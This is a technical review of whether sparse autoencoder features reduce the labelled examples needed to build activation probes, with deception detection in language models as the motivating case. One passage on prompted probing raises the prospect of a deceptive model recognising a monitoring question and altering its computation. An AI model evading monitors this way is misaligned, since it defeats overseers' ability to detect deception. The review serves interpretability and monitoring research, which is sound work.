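*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on more realistic artificial data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tended to occur together, and many formed hierarchies. The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect the feature it matched best. Dense probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974.

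The two scores aren't perfectly comparable. The SAEs were at a disadvantage because their latents had no cut-off fitted to labels, but they also benefited because features that no latent matched didn't lower their score. Labels were plentiful, so the experiment tests the quality of the latents, not how many labels a probe needs. It is mainly useful for showing that the SAEs failed to recover the features cleanly even though every feature was a straight direction in activation space, as SAEs assume.

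### Latents that change between training runs

The random seed used to train an SAE may affect whether it has a useful latent for deception. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, using the same data and changing only the random seed. Only 30 percent of the latents recurred in another run.

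The differences are less drastic than this figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that recur carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Those that don't recur have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, though, they often cover the same small group of directions in every run, and each SAE divides that group differently. If deception occupies such a group, one SAE may have a latent close to the direction an investigator needs, while another requires a combination of several. A dense probe avoids this because it doesn't depend on how an SAE divides the space.

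At least one cause of instability can be repaired. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces it to massive activations, extremely large values that language models produce in a few dimensions at a few tokens. They cause a single direction to account for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the models studied. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with one latent, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Many of these combinations work equally well, so each training run settles on a different one.

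The latents that matter most to the SAE's reconstruction are less likely than others to recur in another run. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In the five most affected models, only 5 to 11 percent of the top 50 recurred, compared with 47 to 63 percent of all latents.

They fix this by subtracting the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models that had the problem, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Reconstruction improved too. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside the dominant direction fell by about a third.

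The repair barely affected probe accuracy. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 selected latents for four tasks, including sentiment and news topics, and average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the repair raised it from 78.9 to 79.3 percent, while a dense probe reached 86.2 percent. Using 100 latents closed more of the gap than the repair did, with accuracy reaching 82.0 percent for the original SAE and 82.9 percent for the repaired one. The defect was therefore not the main reason the SAE probes did worse, although it could be fixed.

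### Information the SAE leaves behind

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and the error can contain information that a classifier needs. Delisle and Tan measured this error for one publicly released Gemma-2-9B SAE with about 16,000 features. The SAE left unexplained 18 percent of the total variance in the activations and 28 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

These percentages don't measure how much information about deception is lost. The training objective rewards an SAE for reproducing directions along which activations vary a lot, but a classifier needs directions along which the classes differ by more than the variation within each class. A small but very consistent difference between lies and honest replies can separate the classes perfectly even if reproducing it barely improves reconstruction. In the calculation above, a concept with d² below λ gets no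 latent, yet a dense probe can detect it if little else varies along the same direction.

The thresholds also discard information, because a weak sign of deception just below a latent's threshold looks the same as no sign. Selecting k latents then removes all the information in the other latents. Smith and colleagues confirmed that some useful information is lost before this selection, since probes trained on the full SAE reconstruction did slightly worse than probes trained on the activations.

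Losing information doesn't always hurt a classifier trained on few examples. If the SAE discards mostly irrelevant variation, the classifier has fewer misleading patterns to learn, and this benefit may outweigh the lost signal. As the number of labels grows, the dense probe gets better at ignoring irrelevant variation, but the SAE probe still can't recover the signal the SAE discarded.

### How a dense probe learns from a few examples

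With ten labelled examples, training a dense probe on Gemma-2-9B with an L2 penalty means choosing only ten coefficients, even though the probe has 3,584 weights. Any part of the weight vector at right angles to all ten examples has no effect on their scores and only adds to the penalty, so training removes it. The remaining weight vector is a combination of the ten example vectors, with one coefficient for each.

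With a strong penalty, the weight vector points along the difference between the average lie and the average honest reply. These averages can be accurate with few examples if the classes are far apart compared with the variation within them.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose lies and honest replies form two round clouds of equal size in D dimensions, with their centres s standard deviations apart. With n examples of each class, a probe that uses the difference between the averages has an AUC of roughly:

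Φ( s² / √(2s² + 4D/n) )

Here Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. The term 4D/n comes from errors in the two averages. For s = 4, the best possible AUC is 0.998, and the formula gives:

| Examples per class | Variation over all 3,584 dimensions | Variation over 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.996 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

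The number of weights in a dense probe doesn't determine how many labels it needs. The probe has 3,584 weights in both columns, but five examples per class are almost useless if the variation within each class fills every dimension, and nearly enough if most of that variation is confined to 50 dimensions. An SAE that isolated the right direction would help enormously in the first case but would help little in the second.

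Real activations don't form round clouds, and which column describes them better may depend on the kind of deception. Detectors can separate instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, which suggests that these classes are far apart and that a dense probe could learn the difference from few examples. Spontaneous lies may be much closer to honest replies. An SAE could help more there, but only if it had a latent for them.

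### Would a perfect dictionary be enough?

Many of these problems come from imperfect SAEs, and an artificial test gives some support to the idea that better ones would help. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, mixed known sparse features into fewer dimensions and trained classifiers to detect whether one particular feature was above 0.5. Some combinations of features appeared only in the test data, so a classifier could learn a feature that had merely accompanied the right one in training.

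A classifier was right about 97 percent of the time on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features, when it was given the true dictionary of feature directions and an algorithm that worked out separately for each input which features were active. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the raw activations. Using the same algorithm with the SAE's own dictionary didn't help much, so the researchers concluded that the SAE had mainly learned the wrong directions. With up to 500 features, an older method of dictionary learning found good directions and reached 92 percent accuracy, compared with 83 percent for the dense probe.

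On real activations, the benefit was much smaller. Across eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the older method averaged 95.8 percent, the dense probe 95.6 percent and the SAE 94.6 percent. These tasks didn't involve new combinations of concepts, so they couldn't show the advantage seen in the artificial data.

The artificial test also made the label depend on a single feature in the dictionary. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAE latents to remove a misleading cue from a classifier, doubts that real tasks are like this. He was responding to Smith and colleagues, who found that SAE probes generalised less well than dense probes to new kinds of harmful request. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents with nothing missing, a sparse probe might still not generalise much better than a dense one. On this view,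 Smith and colleagues tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis might have been true, but it isn't about SAEs, and Marks thought the arguments for it were fairly weak.

Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the experiment, replied that their pessimism about SAEs didn't rest on this result alone. Other practical uses had also failed, SAEs had turned out to have defects such as absorption and missing features, and the few successes seemed niche. Nanda also defended the experiment as evidence, arguing that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have been content with an SAE probe that did slightly worse than a dense one, but took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

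Marks agreed that defects like absorption should lower confidence in SAEs specifically. But Marks thought that when a simple classifier beats an SAE, the broader lesson is that the task needed less interpretability than people had supposed.

The exchange was about new kinds of data, but Marks's objection also applies to small samples. The saving in labels requires a short rule, and a perfect dictionary doesn't guarantee that one exists. Suppose an SAE had one flawless latent for "the model believes this claim" and another for "the model is asserting this claim", and that the model always either asserts the claim or denies it. The model lies when it believes the claim and denies it, or disbelieves it and asserts it. No weighted sum of the two latents separates these lies from the honest cases, so a logistic regression on them would fail with any number of labels. It would succeed only if the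 model also represented the mismatch between belief and assertion, and then a dense probe might find it as well.

Nanda's point is also persuasive. A working dense probe shows that the activations contain a usable direction for the concept. If a sparse probe on the same activations does much worse, the latents don't represent that direction compactly. Whatever the reason, an investigator with five confirmed lies then loses most of the expected saving in labelled examples.

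## What did tests across many datasets with small training sets find?

Kantamneni and colleagues trained SAE probes and dense probes on 113 datasets and found that having SAE probes available brought no average gain at any training size from 2 to 1,024 examples. A few months earlier, the same group had reported that SAE probes seemed to have an advantage when examples were few. Both reports used Gemma-2-9B, the same family of SAEs and many of the same tasks. The main change was in how the researchers decided which probe to count, a decision that matters a great deal with small samples.

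### The first report

The first report covered about 60 two-class tasks, such as recognising spam, ungrammatical sentences, false statements or the nationality of a historical figure. For each task, the researchers trained probes on balanced samples of 2 to 1,024 examples. They tuned each probe using only those examples and scored it on 300 others.

The SAE probe used 100 latents from an SAE with about a million. It competed against five methods that read the activations directly:

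- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activations' principal components, the directions along which they vary most
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

At each training size, the researchers compared the SAE probe with whichever of the five had the highest AUC on the test examples. They counted a win whenever the SAE probe scored higher, by any margin. The SAE probe won 27 percent of all comparisons and 35 percent of those with fewer than 34 training examples. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's methods, but not a replacement for ordinary probes.

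They also reported that the SAE probe's wins and losses were both largest at small training sizes. This makes its performance more variable but doesn't show that it needs fewer labels. An investigator with five confirmed lies would need to know whether deception is a task on which the SAE probe tends to win or lose. In the first report, SAE probes tended to do better on tasks that a single latent could perform alone, which partly answers that question.

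Even a large advantage for the SAE probe could be misleading. The probe had a clear advantage with few examples when telling text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. But its best latent, with an AUC of about 0.8, responded to whether the text ended in a full stop. The ChatGPT texts more often did, while the human texts more often ended in a space. The SAE had reduced the number of labels needed to learn a quirk of the dataset, and the test texts had the same quirk, so the problem didn't show in the score.

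### How large a difference is real?

An AUC measured on 300 examples is an estimate, and another 300 would give a slightly different one. For a test set with m examples of each class and a true AUC of A, a common approximation to the standard error is:

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²) ] / m²

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) approximates the chance that two random positives both score above the same negative, and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) approximates the chance that one positive scores above two random negatives. With A = 0.8 and m = 150, the standard error is about 0.026.

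The difference between two probes' scores is uncertain because each score is uncertain. Their errors are partly correlated, since both probes are scored on the same texts. If that correlation is 0.5 and each score has a standard error of 0.026, the standard error of the difference is also 0.026. A gap on a single dataset therefore needs to be about 0.05 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

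The first report counted smaller gaps as wins. If an SAE probe were truly worse than its competitor by 0.01 on every dataset, and the standard error on the difference were 0.026, it would still win 35 percent of comparisons. If it were worse by 0.016, it would win 27 percent. Win rates like those in the first report can therefore arise even if the SAE probe is never better.

These results don't prove that the SAE probe was never better than the other methods. It was compared with the best of five methods, which the researchers picked by looking at the test scores. They acknowledged that this made the baselines stronger. If all six methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the SAE probe would win only one comparison in six. A smaller bias favoured the SAE probe, because the researchers chose which SAE to use by comparing win rates on the same tests. We can't separate these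 effects by counting wins.

The calculation also doesn't account for chance in which training examples are drawn. A probe trained on five lies about one topic differs from a probe trained on five lies about another, and this variation is largest when samples are smallest. Measuring it requires training probes on several random samples of the same size.

### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues presented the full study at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They kept the five baseline methods and added logistic regressions on latents from SAEs of three widths, with 16 or 128 latents each. They tested 20 training sizes. To judge whether the SAE probes helped, they introduced a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each method is an arrow and the quiver is the set available to a practitioner:

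1. Train the baseline methods on the n labelled examples, and estimate each one's AUC by validation, which means scoring it on labelled examples left out of its training.
2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC, and record its AUC on the separate test set.
3. Add the SAE probes to the set, pick again by validation AUC, and record the test AUC of the new choice.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

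Suppose logistic regression has a validation AUC of 0.90 and a test AUC of 0.85, and an SAE probe has 0.92 and 0.83. A practitioner who chooses by validation AUC picks the SAE probe and gets a test AUC of 0.83, which is 0.02 lower than with logistic regression alone. If the SAE probe's validation AUC had been 0.89, the practitioner would have picked logistic regression, and the gain from having the SAE probe would be zero even if its test AUC were 0.95.

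With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUC fell slightly, as the researchers had expected. SAE probes still did not meaningfully improve results on average with less data, at any of the 20 training set sizes.

The average gain was near zero even though the procedure picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets in the difficult conditions. The gain is exactly zero wherever the choice doesn't change, so the gains and losses on the datasets where it picked SAE probes roughly cancelled out.

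An average over many datasets is also much more precise than a single comparison. If each difference had a standard error of 0.026, the average of 113 independent differences would have a standard error of about 0.002. The actual standard error is larger, because the true differences vary between tasks and many tasks are alike (21 of them involve detecting whether a text contains a particular two-word phrase, such as "living room"). But the paper's test sets were larger than those in the first report, with an average of 1,945 examples and at least 100 in each.

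### Why the conclusion changed

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post accompanying the paper, the two lead researchers explain part of the reversal. They had been excited by wins on some very noisy datasets. But when they chose between the SAE probe and the baseline by validation AUC instead of test AUC, they could no longer reliably pick the better one. They concluded that the earlier wins were "probably correct by chance".

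Choosing the probe with the highest test AUC is misleading because adding another method can never lower the maximum. If two probes are equally good and the difference between their measured AUCs has a standard error of 0.026, the higher one will exceed the true value by about 0.01 on average, so a second probe that adds nothing would appear to raise the AUC by 0.01. Choosing the probe by its validation AUC removes this bias because the test examples play no part in the choice.

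The two reports contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The first report counted how often the SAE probe beat the best baseline, while the paper's quiver test measured how much a practitioner who couldn't see the test scores would gain from having the probe. An SAE probe could beat the best baseline on a third of small samples and still bring no gain in the quiver test if the practitioner couldn't tell from the samples which third it was.

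### Ten labels are too few to choose a probe

A practitioner's choice of method is uncertain, most of all when labels are few. Kantamneni and colleagues validate methods differently depending on the number of training examples. With 2 or 3, they compare methods on the training examples themselves. With 4 to 12, they hold out two at a time and train on the rest. With 13 to 128, they split the examples into six parts and hold out each in turn. Above 128, they hold out a fifth of the examples.

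Ten balanced examples contain only 25 pairs of a positive and a negative, so the validation AUC can be computed from just 25 rankings. The table applies the approximation above to several training sizes, with each trained probe treated as fixed, an assumed true AUC of about 0.8 and the same correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the chance that validation picks the better of two probes whose true AUCs differ by 0.05.

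| Training examples | Standard error of validation AUC | Chance of picking the better probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 63% |
| 34 | 0.08 | 73% |
| 128 | 0.04 | 89% |
| 140 | 0.09 | 72% |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 95% |

The choice becomes less reliable just above 128 examples, because the procedure then validates on 28 examples instead of all of them.

With ten examples, choosing between the probes is not much more accurate than a coin toss, and this can hide a real advantage. Suppose the SAE probe is truly better by 0.05 on 35 percent of datasets and worse by 0.05 on the rest. A practitioner who always knew which probe was better would gain 0.0175 on average from having the SAE probe. One who picks correctly 63 percent of the time would gain 0.011 from the first group and lose 0.012 on the second, for a net change of about −0.001. The quiver test would show no benefit, despite the SAE probe's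 advantage on the first group. With 1,024 examples, the same practitioner would gain about 0.015.

The result at ten examples therefore reflects both the features and the difficulty of choosing between probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that SAE probes may be at a disadvantage because there are several to choose from, and each is another chance for a bad probe to score well in validation. They defend the procedure because a practitioner would face the same problem.

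When SAE probes were compared directly with logistic regression, with no choice between methods, they had the lower average AUC in every condition, including scarce data. This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that SAE features generally reduce the number of labels needed, but they could still have an advantage on some tasks. In the example above, using the SAE probe everywhere would lower the average AUC by 0.015, so a direct comparison would also favour the dense probe.

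To benefit from such an advantage, an investigator would need a reason to expect it before looking at validation scores, and ten labels alone aren't enough to provide one. Knowing that one latent matches the target might be such a reason, given the pattern in the first report.

### The smallest training sets

At the smallest training sizes, validation barely distinguishes between methods. With one positive and one negative example, almost any probe ranks the two correctly, so most methods tie with a perfect AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues break ties in favour of SAE probes, choosing first the narrowest SAE and then the largest number of latents. Their procedure therefore picks SAE probes mostly at these sizes, and how often it picks them there isn't evidence that they work well.

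The tie-breaking rule selects an SAE probe whenever the methods tie, which helpfully brings the test closer to a direct comparison between features. SAE probes brought no average gain in this test either.

One possible explanation is the way the probe selects latents. With one example of each class, ranking latents by their difference in means selects the 128 that differ most between two particular texts, and those differences can easily reflect topic, length and style more than the labelled property. The dense probe has the same problem, but the SAE can reduce it only if the right latent is among those selected and its value stands out. Even four examples can leave many unrelated latents that fit the labels perfectly, as the earlier calculation of lucky matches showed.

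The small training sets in these experiments also differ from what an investigator of deception usually has, which is plenty of honest replies and few deceptive ones. The first report kept the classes balanced, so smaller training sets had fewer positive and negative examples alike. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) and Tyagi and Heimersheim instead vary the number of positive examples.

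### Other models, layers and SAEs

The researchers repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B, using layer 16, the layer where the baselines did best by a slim margin. SAE probes again brought no improvement with scarce data, imbalanced classes or wrong labels. With plentiful data they weren't significantly better than the baselines, although they did well on a few datasets where they had no advantage in Gemma.

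This replication is a weaker test of the features because it used a single SAE, with 128,000 latents and an L0 of 55. For Gemma, the researchers found that SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, and they used the highest L0 available at each width. A Llama SAE with more active latents might have done better.

The choice of layer may also favour the baselines. The Gemma experiments used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there on average. One commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected that a model may represent a concept with a few features at one layer and not at another. A dense probe can make up for a poor layer by combining many features weakly related to the concept, but a probe with only a few latents can't. The commenter suggested letting practitioners choose among several layers as well as several methods. The person who replied agreed that using one layer somewhat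 favoured dense probes but doubted it made a big difference.

The choice of layer can matter for individual latents. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to the Qwen models, found that latents for toxic language worked best in a fairly narrow band of middle-to-late layers. But searching more layers produces more candidate latents, which would make choosing among them even harder for an investigator with ten labels.

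Newer SAEs haven't changed the result much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma-2-2B and found a slight improvement over time that wasn't statistically significant. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a new design clearly beat older SAEs on another benchmark but improved only marginally on these 113 datasets. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the sparse-probing task and scored 92.21 with both SAE latents and raw activations.

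### Wrong labels

Wrong labels are another way of having few good ones. If someone flips a fraction η of the labels at random, the measured difference between the two class averages shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η. When the difference between the classes is small compared with the variation within them, n such labels are worth roughly as much as this many correct ones:

n · (1 − 2η)²

With 1,024 examples, flipping 30 percent of the labels leaves the equivalent of about 164 correct ones, and flipping 45 percent leaves about 10.

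There is good reason to expect SAE probes to handle wrong labels better, because a probe with 128 latents can't fit every error in 1,024 labelled texts, whereas a dense probe has enough weights to fit almost any labelling. The first report used 1,024 examples. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the SAE probe beat logistic regression on more than 40 percent of datasets, and at higher rates of flipping it won on more than 60 percent. Its largest wins were on tasks that involved finding a two-word phrase, where an SAE often has exactly the right latent.

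As the share of flipped labels approaches one half, the labels contain less information and both probes approach guessing. Each then wins about half the time, so the SAE probe's win rate would rise towards 50 percent even if it had no advantage. With 60 datasets, a win rate of 60 percent is only about one and a half standard errors above 50 percent.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression with one SAE probe, which used 128 latents from the narrowest SAE, at 11 levels of label noise from 0 to 50 percent. They didn't use the quiver test because the validation labels were noisy too. The SAE probe did better on many individual datasets but not on average, and the noise level had little effect on how often it beat logistic regression.

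The new way of choosing methods can't fully explain this change, since both reports compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The paper used a much narrower SAE, more datasets and an L1 instead of an L2 penalty. The penalty is unlikely to be the cause, because *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* found no difference in performance between L1 and L2. The result may depend more on the choice of SAE and datasets.

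CoLA, an established collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, contains naturally occurring labelling errors. One latent in the million-latent SAE seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA labels as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences. The majority verdict differed from CoLA's label for 25 percent of them.

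They then compared three classifiers based on the original labels. On the sentences where the models' labels differed from CoLA's, the single latent was the most accurate when scored against the models' labels, followed by a 128-latent probe and then logistic regression. Over all the sentences, the three were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly. It couldn't learn the errors in the labels, or much of the useful information in them. An investigator with doubtful labels for deception would face the same trade-off.

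### Unequal classes

The researchers also varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent. SAE probes gave no average gain in the quiver test at any share, although the procedure picked them more often at the extremes. There was no advantage in the first report either, which used only 34 training examples. At 5 percent, its probes were trained on one or two positive examples, which is close to an investigator's situation.

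The class imbalance makes the first report's test relevant to rare deception but also imprecise. The test examples had the same imbalance as the training examples, so 300 of them would contain about 15 positives. For a true AUC of 0.8, the standard error would be about 0.07, nearly three times as large as with balanced classes. An average over many datasets can still reveal a general advantage, but a comparison on one dataset with so few positives is very weak evidence.

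### Later studies of label needs

Later research has often measured how many labels a classifier needs without comparing SAE features with raw activations. *Qwen-Scope* describes a toxicity detector that needs labels only to choose latents, since it has no weights to fit. The detector uses latents that fire on a much larger share of toxic texts than of clean ones, and classifies a new text as toxic if any of these latents fires on any token. In English, it reached an F1 score above 0.90 with ten latents or fewer.

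Using a tenth of the 4,000 labelled examples per language preserved about 99 percent of the toxicity detector's performance, averaged over 13 languages. This supports the idea that a few hundred labels can identify useful latents when the SAE has them. But without a dense probe trained on the same examples, it doesn't show that SAE features reduce the number of labels needed. The scores are also somewhat optimistic, since they come from whichever layer did best on the evaluation texts. Toxic language is common on the web, so an SAE is more likely to have learned latents for it than for a model's own lies.

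In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used much smaller samples. They trained classifiers to assign scientific papers to eight fields, using between 1 and 256 labelled papers per field. At each size, they tested every method on the same five random training samples, which reduces the influence of a lucky draw. They compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that encode the average activation over a whole passage.

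The best features came from an SAE trained to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage in the same document. This training favours information that the two passages share, such as their subject, which the classification task depended on. The number of labels needed therefore depends on what information the SAE learned to preserve. The same training may not help detect deception, because a lie may occupy one sentence and leave no trace in the next passage. The classification test did not include a dense probe, so it only compares SAEs with one another.

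*Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) compares the two kinds of feature at several training sizes, using a model of proteins instead of language. Such comparisons can be uncertain. With eight training examples, some correlations between predicted and measured function had uncertainties nearly as large as the correlations themselves (0.10 ± 0.09 on one protein and 0.18 ± 0.15 on another).

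The number of labels needed also varies greatly between concepts. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 artificial conversations, with eight random samples at each size. For each concept, it estimated how many examples a probe needed to reach half of its eventual improvement. The choice of concept and evaluation set explained 42 to 45 percent of the variation in this number. The language model that wrote the conversations, the model being probed and the detail of the instructions together explained much less.

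According to that study, the number of labels needed depends mainly on how many kinds of conversation the examples have to cover, rather than on how difficult each kind is. Deception takes many forms, including invented facts, omissions and false reports of finished work. None of the 113 datasets has labels for whether a model is deceiving anyone, and the closest ones have labels for whether a statement or an answer is true. The average result across these datasets is good evidence that SAE features don't generally reduce the number of labels needed, but it doesn't show how many examples of deception would be enough.

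## Why do some studies report an advantage for sparse autoencoder probes?

Most of the reported advantages come from comparing SAE probes that used every token of a text with dense probes that used only the last one. Extra tokens can help a classifier whatever features it uses, so these comparisons don't show that SAE features reduce the number of labels needed. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave dense probes a good way to combine tokens, SAE probes no longer did better in more than half of the cases where they had been ahead.

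Four studies of language models reported favourable results for sparse autoencoder probes. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained detectors for prompts about biological weapons in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024). Gallifant, Chen and colleagues tested toxicity and jailbreak detection, among other tasks, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025). Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI compared several ways of monitoring ChatGPT in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, described a detector of personal data that it built for the Japanese technology firm Rakuten in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025).

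| Study | What the SAE probe reads | What the dense probe reads | Attention probe among the baselines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Each latent's maximum over all tokens, or the last token | Each activation's maximum over all tokens, or the last token | No |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Each latent's sum over all tokens, turned into 0 or 1 | The last token | No |
| Tillman and Mossing | Each latent's maximum over all tokens | The last token | No |
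| Goodfire | Each token separately | Each token separately | Yes |

### Two early results

Bricken and colleagues presented their work as preliminary. They trained classifiers on artificial prompts to separate harmful biology questions from harmless ones. They used a small 18-layer model and then Claude 3 Sonnet, for which the SAE had a million latents. They also added biology text to the SAEs' training data. With maximum pooling, the SAE probe did about as well as or slightly better than the dense probe on the artificial test prompts. On the one human dataset, the dense probe did slightly better.

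The SAE probe's clearest advantage was on prompts that the researchers had translated into other languages or rewritten in an encoding such as base64, where it reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the dense probe. The researchers did not vary the size of the training set, so this is evidence about unfamiliar kinds of input, not about small training sets.

Their other findings weaken the case that the latents isolate the concept. In one last-token test, a classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the latents. Another latent fired on instructions about academic formatting, which were associated with harmless requests in the artificial data. This latent helped the researchers find the shortcut, but both the SAE probe and the dense probe had learned it. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both probes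 rated almost all of the prompts harmless.

Gallifant and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder probe on the whole text but their dense probe on only the last token. For the sparse autoencoder probe, they summed each latent's values over the text, set the result to 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on these values for all the latents. The sum grows with the number of tokens, so these features also carry information about the text's length.

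For toxicity detection in several languages, one paper reports F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for SAE features and 0.80 to 0.85 for the dense probe, with training sets ranging from a tenth of the data to all of it. These ranges don't show whether the gap grows as labels become scarce. The gap is also much smaller in the paper's detailed results, which include 12 comparisons across two versions of Gemma-2-9B, three layers, and original and translated texts. The SAE features scored higher in seven, lower in four and the same in one. The largest difference was 0.014, and the average was below 0.001.

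Kantamneni and colleagues found that converting pooled latents to 0 or 1 made their SAE probes worse. They pooled by taking the maximum instead of the sum, so the test isn't an exact replication, but it gives little reason to think that the conversion itself explains the advantage.

### Four monitoring tasks on ChatGPT

Tillman and Mossing provide more direct evidence about the amount of labelled data, because they plotted AUC against the number of positive training examples. They used a snapshot of ChatGPT-4o and an SAE with 512,000 latents, about 64 of which were active on each token. They trained the SAE on 136 billion tokens of general text and then 7.7 billion tokens of conversations, without adding data for the tasks they planned to test.

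Two of the tasks were detecting harassment and violence in 2,610 passages that experts had labelled. A third was classifying about 10,000 film reviews as positive or negative. For the fourth, hallucination, the model answered each of several thousand obscure factual questions five times. The dataset included only the questions it had answered correctly all five times or incorrectly all five times, and the probe had to tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

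Detecting hallucination is the closest of these tasks to detecting deception, although a wrong answer isn't necessarily a lie. All five answers to each selected question have the same label, so a probe can succeed by recognising questions the model can't answer, without assessing the answers themselves.

The SAE probe took each latent's maximum over the passage and then selected 1,000 latents in the standard way. It beat a last-token dense probe on most tasks, which is how Tillman and Mossing summarised the result. But on sentiment, it did worse than the last-token probes when there were few labels. The researchers suggested that the last token already contained most of the information about sentiment, so the other tokens mainly added noise.

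They tested this explanation by applying the SAE to the last token only, so that both probes read the same token. The sentiment probe improved, and a version that used the SAE encoder's output before the sparsity step performed about as well as the dense probe. The SAE had therefore not caused the earlier loss, but it did not produce a gain either.

### Asking the model before probing it

The most label-efficient method in these experiments was prompted probing, which doesn't use an SAE. To detect violence, for example, Tillman and Mossing gave the model a passage, followed by a question about whether it contained violence and an instruction to answer yes or no. They then trained an ordinary dense probe on the activations at the last token of this prompt.

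Prompted probing beat the plain last-token probe, most clearly when labels were few. With many labels, it performed about as well as the SAE probe. We would expect this pattern from a method that reduces the number of labels needed. A likely reason is that the question in the prompt leads the model to collect the relevant information at the last token, so the probe has less to learn from the labels.

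The model can also answer the question directly, which requires no labels. The researchers measured how much more likely it was to output "Yes" than "No" as its next word, and probes beat this baseline only with enough training data. The exception was hallucination, where all the probes did much better than the model's own answers. Adding as many as 32 labelled examples to the prompt didn't improve the answers, and made them worse on harassment and violence.

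The researchers tried combining prompted probing with the SAE only on harassment, where it gave little further benefit. They proposed that the question makes the model gather information from earlier tokens, while maximum pooling gathers it without relying on the model. This overlap would explain why using both adds little.

Prompted probing has two drawbacks. The first is that the model must process the passage again with the question added, although it can do most of that work once for several questions if they all come at the end. The second, which matters more for deception, is that a deceptive model might detect that the question is a form of monitoring and change what it computes. A probe that reads the original conversation doesn't give the model this cue. Tillman and Mossing believe their good results on hallucination show that this isn't yet a problem, but they call for tests on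 models that have an incentive to deceive their monitors.

### Why maximum pooling works on latents

Tillman and Mossing found that maximum pooling greatly improved SAE probes but made dense probes worse. Maximum pooling takes the highest value of each input separately across a text, so its result depends on the choice of axes, as the L1 penalty does. Each input to a dense probe is an activation dimension that contributes to many features, and its highest value may come from any of them.

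Taking the maximum over tokens can almost erase a signal that is visible at a single token. Suppose one activation dimension varies across 100 tokens like independent standard normal noise, and a lie raises it by one standard deviation at one token. The maximum over the 100 tokens is about 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.43, and the lie raises that average by only about 0.04.

Suppose a latent is 0 throughout every honest reply and 3 at one token of every lie. Its maximum over the reply is 0 for honest replies and 3 for lies, wherever that token occurs, so a probe trained on the maximum doesn't have to learn which token to read.

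The zeros may not be essential to pooled SAE probes. Tillman and Mossing also pooled the encoder's output before the step that sets most latents to zero, and the resulting probe did equally well. In the example with 100 noisy tokens, raising one value by five standard deviations instead of one would lift the average maximum from about 2.5 to about 5, even though no values are set to zero. Pooling requires a direction along which the concept stands out strongly from the background, and the SAE's training can supply such directions.

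Averaging is another way to combine tokens, and it doesn't depend on the axes. The researchers tried it for dense probes, after scaling each token's activations to the same length, and it did much worse than using the last token. An average gives every token the same weight, so a signal on one token out of 100 shrinks by a factor of 100. A dense probe that uses the whole text therefore needs a better way to weight the tokens.

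### Giving dense probes the same tokens

An attention probe learns which tokens to use. It has two weight vectors, q and v, each as long as an activation vector. For a text with activation vectors x₁ to x_T, it computes:

a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σᵤ exp(q · xᵤ)

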